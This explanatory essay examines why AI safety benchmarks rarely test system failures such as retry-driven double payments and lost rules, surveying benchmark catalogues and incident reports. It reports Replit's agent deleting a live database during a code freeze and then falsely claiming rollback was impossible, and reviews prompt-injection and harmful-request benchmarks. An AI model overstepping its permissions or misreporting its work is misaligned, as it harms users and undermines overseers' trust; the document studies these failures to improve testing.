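# System failures in AI safety benchmarks: why they are rarely tested and what testing them would take

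## What is a system failure, and how does it differ from an unsafe answer?

AI safety benchmarks are standardised tests for harmful behaviour in artificial intelligence. Each has a fixed set of test cases and a scoring rule, so different laboratories can run the same test and compare results. A typical benchmark gives a language model a list of harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on building a bomb, and counts how often the model refuses. Others disguise the requests, as an attacker might, to test whether the model still refuses. Both kinds test the model's answer, a piece of text that a human or another model can label safe or unsafe.

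Many products that run on language models now take actions as well as answer questions, such as issuing refunds and editing databases. They can do damage during ordinary work even when nothing they write is objectionable. A system failure is harm, or a broken constraint, that arises in ordinary operation, without an attacker, from how a model and the parts around it work together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that safety evaluation in machine learning has largely concentrated on compliance with harmful requests, which is a separate issue from the consequences of failing at a legitimate task.

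### The parts of a deployed system

In an online shop that uses AI to serve its customers, the model is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. It only produces text, but some of that text follows a format that other software reads as a command, such as a call to a refund tool with an order number and an amount. An agent is a model that acts over several steps by calling tools. The scaffold is the software that runs the agent. It holds the prompts and the planning loop, passes tool results back to the model, sets the rules for retrying a call and manages what stays in memory. The deployed system is everything the shop has put into service, including the agent and its tools, data, permissions and servers, along with the customers and any employees who monitor it.

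*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), uses a coarser division between the model as core engine and the system as the complete product. It also shows how the effects of one weakness can depend on where the model is used. A hallucination, meaning a confident statement without any basis, may be an invented historical fact from a bare model or an invented refund policy from a customer-service chatbot, while an agent with access to payments may process the wrong refund.

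### A refund paid twice

A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The agent finds the order and confirms that it qualifies for a refund. Then the following happens.

1. The agent calls the refund tool for £40.
2. The payment service sends £40 to the customer's card and records the payment.
3. The confirmation gets stuck on its way back. After thirty seconds the scaffold stops waiting and hands the model a timeout message.
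4. The agent calls the tool again, with the same order and the same amount.
5. The payment service treats the call as a new request and pays another £40. This time the confirmation arrives, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

The model wrote perhaps four sentences to the customer, in which it apologised for the kettle, offered a refund, explained that the payment system was slow, and confirmed the refund. A toxicity filter would flag none of them. Neither would a refusal test, since the request was legitimate and refusing it would have been a mistake. Even a fact-checker who had only the conversation would pass the closing line, because a refund is on its way and the harm appears only in the shop's ledger.

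A scorer that checks the ledger can still miss a system failure if it checks for the wrong thing. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had to send $200 through the payment app Venmo to each of eight coworkers. The experimenters arranged for the first payment, to a coworker called Alex, to go through but return a server error. In one run, the agent checked its list of payments, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In another, it sent the payments again, starting with Alex. He got $400, the balance ran out, and the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's evaluator missed this because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200, and a second $200 payment to Alex passes both checks.

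Engineers of distributed systems typically prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry so that the receiving service can recognise the repeat and not act twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that agent architectures have not systematically adopted such remedies. The usual methods for helping agents recover from mistakes are designed for cases where the agent chose badly and should try again. Here the agent chose correctly and the action had already worked, so trying again causes damage by repeating it.

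The payment protocol itself can lack the guard. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) compares two interfaces of one checkout protocol, ACP. The ordinary web interface requires a key for operations that change a checkout. The interface that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, does not, and in the paper's formal model a replayed completion can repeat both the payment and the order. This is a proof about the specification and does not show that any customer has paid twice. The other obvious remedy, checking before a retry, can also fail. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes a test tool that publishes social-media posts, and on Weibo a new post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list. An agent that checks before the post appears will not find it and may post again.

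### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably trust a computing system, has a vocabulary for chains of this kind. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never affect the delivered service, and many faults stay dormant until some condition activates them.

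When one component fails, the failure is an external fault for any component that depends on it. An external fault does harm only if the component it reaches has an internal weakness, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. In the shop, the payment service failed by replying too late, and the late reply was an external fault for the agent. The agent's vulnerability was a retry path that sends no idempotency key. It may have been in the scaffold for months, harmless as long as replies came on time. The error was a mismatch between the agent's record, where the refund was still open, and the ledger, where it was paid. Neither the shop nor the customer had lost anything yet, and checking the ledger would have corrected the error, but the refund was then paid a second time, which was the failure.

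A service can also have a timing failure, where the result comes late or never, or a content failure, where something arrives but is wrong or unusable. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to an agent's tool calls. Its content failures range from a slightly altered value through data of the wrong type to an explicit error message in place of the result. An error message at least shows the agent that the call failed. If a refund tool instead returns a well-formed but wrong order total, the agent has no reason to stop and carries the wrong figure into every later step. Faults also differ in persistence, since some last, some happen once, and some come and go.

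### Where the borders run

Three related problems fall outside the definition. Misuse is a person using a working system for a harmful purpose. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a product review. A model with misaligned goals pursues something that its developers did not intend, and in the worst case sabotages their work. Avižienis and colleagues similarly separate malicious from nonmalicious faults, and class an attack as a malicious fault from outside. This distinction concerns causes, and both kinds of fault can expose the same weakness. A fraudster who learned to delay the shop's confirmations could collect double refunds at will because of the same missing key. The repair would be identical, but the tests would differ because only an attacker looks for the worst case.

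Suppose now that the agent has the £40 order in its input but calls the refund tool for £400. Every tool works and no message is lost; the model produced the wrong number. Iannillo and colleagues exclude faults inside the model from their tests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts failures into four levels (technical component, operational loop, the agent's conduct, network and governance) and puts unsupported output at the component level. If the payment service compares the amount with the order and rejects the call, the error goes no further. If the service pays, the wrong refund is partly due to a missing check, which was the shop's responsibility. A hallucinated argument is therefore a model error that becomes a system failure once the surrounding parts act on it. Testing the model alone can measure how often wrong amounts appear, but measuring how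 many get paid requires testing the system.

It is harder to recognise when the scaffold has dropped an instruction. The shop's prompt requires an employee's approval for any refund above £100. Late in a long conversation, the scaffold shortens the earlier text to make room, a step called context compaction, and the summary leaves the rule out. The agent then refunds £300 without asking anyone. The model never received the rule in its input for that step, but an investigator worried about misaligned goals could easily mistake the refund for disobedience. Rerunning the step with the rule restored would help to locate the fault. If the agent now asks for approval, the fault is probably in the scaffold; if it still issues the refund without asking, the fault is more likely to be in the model. A well-trained model might query a large refund even without the rule, but the scaffold would still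 be faulty. Pan and colleagues allow one incident to span several levels, which fits this case because the loop lost a check and the agent exceeded its authority.

### Reliable and unsafe, unreliable and safe

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that more reliable parts do not necessarily make a system safer. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Neither implies the other. For example, the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had met its specification. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, which was normal for those legs. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, in line with its requirements, and shut down the engines.

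Whether any part failed in the double refund depends on the payment service's documentation. If it allows a reply to take a minute, then the service met its specification, the retry rule ran as written, and the model called the right tool with the right amount. Leveson calls such an event a component interaction accident. Avižienis and colleagues would still find a fault in the specification, because they hold that a service can also fail when its specification describes its function inadequately. The disagreement is mostly about terms, but it matters in practice because an investigator who looks only for broken parts will find none.

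A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that dependably makes its product while releasing toxic material. Similarly, a refund agent that repeats every call until it receives a confirmation completes nearly all refunds but overpays when a reply goes missing. An agent that stops at the first timeout and passes the case to an employee is less reliable but safer, because it completes fewer refunds but avoids this kind of double payment. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of retry decisions, therefore counts duplicates and omissions separately. Stopping is not always safer, though, since a missing order may do more harm than a double one when an agent orders medicine for a hospital ward.

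Rabanser and colleagues keep the two properties apart in their scoring. Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

that is, one minus the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a constraint, multiplied by the average severity of those breaches on a scale up to 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average. The reason is easy to see with numbers: an agent that causes harm of the highest severity in 1% of tasks, and none in the rest, scores 0.99. Averaged with other scores, that would pass for excellence.

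### Does safety belong to the model or to the system?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context. Their main example is the phishing email. A message about an urgent deadline, with a link to click, reads like ordinary office email. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. To prevent phishing through the model alone, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

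The essay is mostly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument applies to accidents "less strongly". For system failures, it seems to apply more strongly than they suggest. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, don't determine whether a payment service honours an idempotency key. Traditional safety engineering started from context long before language models existed. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how it assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. They call this downstream safety, in contrast to upstream work on frontier models, which looks at dangers beyond any specific application.

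Some dangers do come from the model itself. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Dangerous knowledge is the clearest case for his view, above all in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. According to a passage quoted in the essay *The Open-Weight Problem*, refusal training leaves the unsafe knowledge in the weights, and further training can easily remove the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accordingly counts the curation of training data among the most important techniques for reducing the risk of releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the information a bioterrorist needs is on the internet anyway and that the laboratory work is the hard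 part. That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and needs to be reassessed with each new release.

Whether a double payment occurs also depends partly on the model. On synthetic software-engineering tasks, Liu and colleagues kept a tool's contract the same and changed only the description of a spare key next to the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. A shop could therefore introduce double refunds by switching models, or by rewording a field's description while keeping the same model.

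## How many AI safety benchmarks test for system failures?

A shop that wanted to compare models before such a switch would find few published benchmarks that cover double payments and similar failures. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and sorts them by the risks they cover. Robustness and reliability is the only one of its ten risk categories that is not the main subject of any benchmark. This result depends on which papers the search could find and on which category each kind of failure falls under.

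### Forty benchmarks for agents

Li and colleagues searched for benchmarks between January and March 2026. Each query combined a subject (agent, LLM or autonomous), a concern (safety, security, risk or alignment) and a type of work (benchmark, evaluation or dataset). They also followed citations from three well-known benchmarks and went through the proceedings of five conferences. To enter the main list, a benchmark had to test agents that use tools, run code or act on an environment. It also had to measure safety, security or alignment explicitly and have enough published material for others to repeat the test. They put five related works, such as a dataset for training safer models, on a separate list.

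The first author then decided, for each benchmark and each risk, whether the risk was a stated objective, whether some test cases only touched on it, or neither. Multi-agent risks are an objective of nine benchmarks, memory of seven, and privacy and loss of control of six each. Prompt injection and tool misuse are objectives of five each, misuse and misaligned goals of four each, and harm to the agent's surroundings of three, all of them about household robots. Some benchmarks count in more than one category.

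No benchmark focuses mainly on robustness and reliability. This category covers actions based on hallucinations, errors that grow over the steps of a plan, and safe behaviour that disappears when someone rewords a request. Seven benchmarks touch on it, but at least two of them test how agents respond to attacks. In BAD-ACTS, a compromised agent manipulates the others, and AgentLAB subjects agents to long attacks.

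Most of the test environments also produce few failures on their own. Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real or imitation tools. Four use containers, in which the agent works with real software such as a command line. One uses live websites, and in one a language model simulates the tools. Tools in a sandbox typically answer promptly and correctly unless the designer makes them fail, so an agent that retries dangerously could complete a whole benchmark without receiving a late reply. Someone has to stage the faults in a container too.

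Li and colleagues also argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer. They cite OpenAgentSafety, a container benchmark where agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks even when the prompts were harmless, and ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools and the failure rate was 23.9%. This comparison is weak evidence because the two benchmarks use different tasks and the 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent that ToolEmu's developers tested.

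Twenty-four of the benchmarks report safety but not usefulness. Twelve others report the two separately, three combine them in one score, and one measures unnecessary refusals. Leaving out usefulness is a serious problem when testing for system failures, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid a harmful retry is to stop working whenever something looks odd. A refund agent that refuses every refund gets a perfect score on a benchmark that measures only safety, since it never pays anyone twice.

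### The wider field

Most safety benchmarks do not involve agents. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, including tests for social bias, toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request). The paper describes its counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

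According to the review, 170 of the 210 benchmarks test risks their designers defined in advance, using triggers also chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety evaluators rarely test, such as distribution shift, where the data a model encounters in use differ from its training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. One of these, LLMArena, revealed herding among agents.

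The figure of 170 is weaker evidence about system failures than it might seem. A test that delays a payment confirmation and counts double refunds would have a predefined risk and a predefined trigger, so it would add one to the 170. The figure shows that benchmark designers mostly look for problems they already expect, which could include double refunds.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 use single-turn tests, in which the evaluator sends the model one message and scores one reply. The double refund cannot happen in such a test, because it takes at least two tool calls. That leaves at most 67 benchmarks that could test for this kind of failure, and the review does not show how many of them do.

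Many of the same benchmarks are among the 166 that rely on pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Such a rate gives a £40 overpayment the same weight as a deleted customer database. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in 14 of those. Among 40 agent benchmarks, Li and colleagues found only two that weight harm by severity.

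### Where the survey's categories put system failures

Counting only the benchmarks in the robustness category would miss some tests for system failures, because these failures fall under several of the survey's categories. The table shows where some common kinds of system failure fall in Li and colleagues' categories.

| System failure | Category in the survey | Benchmarks with this category as an objective | Closest test in the survey |
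|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tool call during a legitimate task | Tool misuse | 5 | ToolEmu, OpenAgentSafety |
| Private data leaked in ordinary work | Privacy | 6 | MAGPIE |
| Safety rule lost in context compaction | Memory | 7 | None |
| Error that spreads from agent to agent | Multi-agent risks | 9 | None |
| Error that grows over one agent's plan | Robustness and reliability | 0 | Partial coverage only |
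| Tool that times out or goes down | No category mentions it | – | None described |

Some of these benchmarks do detect harm that occurs without an attacker. ToolEmu has 144 test cases in which an agent could cause harm while carrying out a request, for instance by sending money to the wrong account. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real risks. OpenAgentSafety gives agents 356 tasks with a working command line, browser and messaging service. In MAGPIE, several agents have to cooperate on a task while each keeps certain information private. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, revealed up to 50.7% of the sensitive information despite explicit instructions to protect it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1%.

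These three benchmarks test for harm in ordinary operation, so the zero does not mean that nobody does. The harm they test for, however, comes from the model's own choices. As Li and colleagues describe them, none of the three makes a tool fail or removes an instruction from the agent's memory.

The number of benchmarks for a risk can hide gaps in what they test, and memory is the clearest example. Seven benchmarks set out to test memory, more than for most other risks, but all seven test attacks, such as poisoned documents in a database that the agent consults. None tests whether a safety rule is preserved when the scaffold summarises a long conversation, although every agent with a limited context eventually has to shorten its history. Similarly, none of the nine multi-agent benchmarks tests how one agent's mistake spreads through a chain of other agents.

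None of the ten definitions mentions a tool that times out or goes down. The double refund might count as tool misuse or as an error that grows over a plan, but neither fits well because the problem began with the payment service. The survey's recommendations also don't require any tool to fail. Li and colleagues want robustness benchmarks to include at least five paraphrases of each test case, plans with five or more tool calls, unsafe actions that result from hallucinations, and repeated runs with confidence intervals.

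### Does a reliability test count as a safety test?

The search terms did not include "reliability" or "robustness". ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for agents, came out in January 2026 while the search was under way, but it is in neither the catalogue nor the reference list. The queries may have missed it, or the rule that a benchmark must explicitly measure safety may have excluded it. Other missing work includes RetryBench, the fault tests by Iannillo and colleagues, and the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, though some of it may have appeared too late for the search.

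There is a case for the narrow filter Li and colleagues use, which excludes benchmarks that measure only task performance, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. Without some such rule, every capability test would count as a safety test, because any failed task might harm someone, even though most only waste time. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety also supports the filter, since a system with a high reliability score may still behave dangerously.

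But the label on a paper mostly reflects which research community it comes from. The shop loses the same £40 whether the test that could have predicted the loss is called a safety benchmark or a reliability benchmark. Yu and colleagues define AI safety more widely, as any endeavour dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems, and recommend that evaluators treat well-known failures of machine learning as safety problems. Under that definition, a test of tool outages would count as a safety test if its purpose was to prevent harm.

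A more useful criterion is what the scorer records. RetryBench would qualify because it counts duplicate actions, and so would the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which scores broken constraints. A test that records only whether the agent finished the task would not qualify, however many faults it contained, because it could not distinguish an agent that stopped from one that paid twice. By this criterion, some benchmarks test for system failures as of 2026, but far fewer than test for attacks and harmful requests.

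The coding is a lesser worry. The first author made the initial assignments alone, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change in 99.1% of the 450 cells, but Li and colleagues say this figure probably overstates the reliability of the coding, because the models were given the existing answers to check. A second human reader might well have counted one of the seven partial entries as full. ST-WebAgentBench, for instance, includes robustness among the six dimensions of its policies for web agents. But a count of one or two instead of zero would hardly change the conclusion.

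The survey's list also ends in March 2026. In June, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint test of whether agents leak data in routine workflows, with no attacker involved. They note that recent work on agent safety has concentrated on adversarial misuse and on dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Each institute built its own scenarios, scaffolds, tool environments and scoring criteria, and the report gives results from both versions. This is a test for system failures, but it would belong under privacy in the survey's scheme, so the count in the robustness column would still be zero.

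### Can other safety scores stand in for the missing ones?

Li and colleagues checked whether models that do well on one safety benchmark generally do well on others. If so, a good score for refusing harmful requests might be some evidence about untested failures too. They compared twelve models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test prompt injection; and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules under pressure to meet a performance target.

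They measured agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic for comparing several rankings of the same items. One adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks and looks at how far the totals spread out:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared distances between each model's total and the average total. If every benchmark puts the models in the same order, the totals lie as far apart as they can and W is 1. If good ranks on one benchmark cancel out bad ranks on another, the totals bunch together and W approaches 0. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average.

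Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94 for the eleven models that had results on all four benchmarks. The p-value means that unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. They conclude there is no evidence that the benchmarks rank models alike. Their most striking example is xAI's Grok 4.20, which was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

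The data could not have shown much agreement in any case. Ten of the eleven models had an attack success rate of exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranked them. On AgentHarm, each model faced only 50 requests. Most had unsafe scores between 0.04 and 0.20 with wide, largely overlapping confidence intervals, so a rerun could easily have changed their order.

The AgentDojo results raise a more serious doubt. According to the survey, injection attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models of early 2026. That would mean each model carried out the attacker's goal in all 250 cases. The documentation of Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark, gives much lower rates for older models. In runs from June 2025, its default attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against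 GPT-4o. Stronger attacks exist, but this version does not include them.

Li and colleagues seem to have used the same version, since their setup includes an extra set of office tasks that the US AI safety institute added to it. A reversed scale could explain the 100%. The Inspect Evals documentation defines the "security" score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite. The survey computes attack success as one minus security. If the software's score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would make the safest models look the most vulnerable.

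Li and colleagues defend the result by arguing that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and that the models ranked in much the same order in four of AgentDojo's five task areas. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the scale were reversed in every area. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI centre previously fixed various bugs in AgentDojo's default attack scenarios. This doesn't prove that the column is reversed, but the 100% rates are not safe to rely on until someone has checked the original scores.

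The direction of the AgentDojo column also affects W. With eleven models and four benchmarks, S can be at most 1,760. The rounded scores in the survey give S = 267 and a W of about 0.15, close to the published figure. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises S to 784 and W to about 0.45. The standard correction for tied ranks, needed because of the many zeros on InjecAgent, raises W further to about 0.56, and the agreement would be statistically significant at the 5% level. With the column reversed, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks, so it would no longer be the survey's best example of disagreement.

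Even strong agreement would not solve the shop's problem, because all four benchmarks test requests, attacks or incentives, and none of them delays a confirmation or drops a rule from memory. Even models from the same family differed in RetryBench, so a refusal score is unlikely to predict how a model handles a retry.

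## What have system failures done in real deployments?

Because so few benchmarks test for system failures, much of the evidence about them comes from products already in use. Three incidents are documented well enough to reconstruct. In the first, an agent deleted a live database. In the other two, one developer's models gave worse answers for weeks although their weights had not changed, and the developer's tests missed the cause.

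### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit is a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software at a user's request. In July 2025, the agent failed during a 12-day coding experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them.

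1. The agent, while working on the development version, deleted data from the production database, the one that the live product used.
2. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.
3. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). Separating the databases adds the barrier that was missing, because the freeze was only an instruction and the agent had the access it needed to break it.

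It is less clear why the agent issued the deletion. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated the explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. An explanation that a model generates after the event is poor evidence of the cause. NDTV reports that Masad promised a post-mortem to determine exactly what had happened, so Replit had evidently not settled the question by then.

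A test of the model alone could have measured how often it ignores instructions such as a code freeze, but it could not have detected that an agent in development could write to the production database. If the databases had been separate, Lemkin would have lost only a test copy from the same mistake.

The agent's false statement about the rollback was a second failure, and potentially the worse one. The lasting damage was small because Lemkin did not believe it. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature as covering database changes, so the correct answer existed, but the agent either did not have it or did not use it. To find this weakness, a tester would have to break something in the complete product and then ask the agent how to repair it.

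### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across the servers, and two days later the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected more than others.

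The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on one type of chip on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third is an example of what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes missing from the list, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. That bug appeared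 only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and by releasing them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which leaves the final score almost unchanged. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic had not been testing continuously on its production servers, and afterwards promised to start. Testing the same weights on a correctly configured server would not have revealed the faults, because they were not in the weights. Even on the production servers, a hundred test requests in early August would on average have included fewer than one misrouted request.

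Anthropic describes the harm as bad answers, so the failure mainly reduced answer quality. But if an agent had a refund tool, a wrong token could put a wrong digit in the refund amount.

### A coding agent that forgot its reasons

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a new wave of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes in the scaffold, the software around the models. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. Another instructed the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls.

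The remaining change was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning only once, if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working but had less and less record of its reasons. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Li and colleagues cite a similar but more dangerous fault, in which context compaction removed a user's safety instructions and the agent then took destructive actions.

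The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that the staff were using different builds from the public. Testers could easily have left a session in the public version idle for an hour, resumed it, and checked over several turns whether the earlier reasoning was still there, but nobody seems to have thought of combining these steps.

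The three changes did not affect the API, the interface through which other developers call the same models directly. Model-level tests of Claude Opus 4.6 run through the API would therefore have shown no decline, even while people using it in Claude Code were getting worse results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves did not cause the problem.

### What can incidents establish without a count of uneventful runs?

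These incidents are anecdotes, and they don't establish a failure rate. Lemkin's deletion is one event in an unknown number of sessions. One deletion in a thousand sessions would make the agent unfit for use, but one in a billion might compare well with human engineers. Aviation regulators can set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (cited by Rabanser and colleagues) because flight hours are counted.

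Some failures are more likely to become public than others. Lemkin had an audience and posted screenshots, but a shop that loses £40 to a double refund may never notice. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit together with an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Such a list is probably biased towards dramatic failures, and it can't be used to rank the companies involved or to show that agents are getting more dangerous.

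Some conclusions don't need a failure rate, though. One case is enough to show that a failure can happen, as when Replit's agent deleted a database, which Masad said should never be possible. An incident can also reveal that a safeguard is missing, even if it affected only one user. Replit did not need to know how often its agent deleted databases before separating development databases from production ones.

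Anthropic's two post-mortems offer more than anecdotes because the company could test for causes experimentally. To study the length limits, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that the scaffold gives the model) and measured the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction. The evidence on the 2025 compiler bug is less certain because Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change as a precaution.

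Anthropic also published the share of all requests that a fault affected, which incident reports rarely include. The share depends heavily on whether one counts requests or users. The routing error affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Exposure also depended on where customers bought access to the model. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. These figures count the requests and users that the fault reached, and nobody knows how many of the bad answers did harm.

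InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her files include uneventful sessions as well as bad ones, so they are better evidence of a trend than a collection of complaints would be. However, Anthropic's post-mortem does not confirm every claim she made.

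### The same model in different systems

Incidents also lack a comparison, because nobody ran Lemkin's project again with the same model in a different system. Several experiments have made this kind of comparison. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) built a test framework, SafeAgents, and used it to run GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in six systems. One was a single agent. The others were groups of agents, either centralised, with an orchestrator that plans and assigns the work, or decentralised, with agents that pass work among themselves. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each system carried out in full.

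| System | RedCode (harmful code) | ASB (prompt injection) | SafeArena (harmful web tasks) | AgentHarm (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Magentic, centralised | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| LangGraph, centralised | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenAI Agents, centralised | 69.8 | 70.7 | – | unclear |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
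| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

One cell is unclear because the published outcomes for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113%.

These are attacks and malicious requests, so they are not system failures in the sense used here, but they show how much the system matters. On RedCode, replacing the single agent with the Magentic group raised the rate of completed harm from 62.5% to 83.7% because Magentic refused fewer tasks. The single agent refused 27.6% of the tasks, either at once or partway through, and Magentic refused 3.6%. Both tried but failed to complete slightly under 10%.

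Arora and colleagues attribute part of Magentic's weakness to the way it divides work. Its orchestrator gives the other agents one small step at a time, such as opening a website or clicking a button, and an agent that sees only one step cannot judge its purpose. This explanation is plausible, but the frameworks differ in several ways. Magentic also did less harm than the single agent on SafeArena and AgentHarm, so the results do not support a general rule that groups of agents are more dangerous.

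A low completion rate can also come from failed attempts rather than refusals. The centralised LangGraph group completed only 52.8% of the RedCode tasks, less than the single agent, but it also refused less than half as often. It did less harm because it tried and failed at 34.9% of the tasks. A more capable model in the same group might complete many of those.

Later work also found no consistent direction. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports attack success up to 3.8 times higher under some architectures. A star design, in which one central agent directs the rest, was the riskiest on a web browser test. On two other tests, it was the safest multi-agent design and a chain of agents was the riskiest. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to expect safe agents to form a safe system. It constructs pairs of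 agents that are each safe on every input and proves that the system they form is unsafe. It does not show that such pairs are common among real products.

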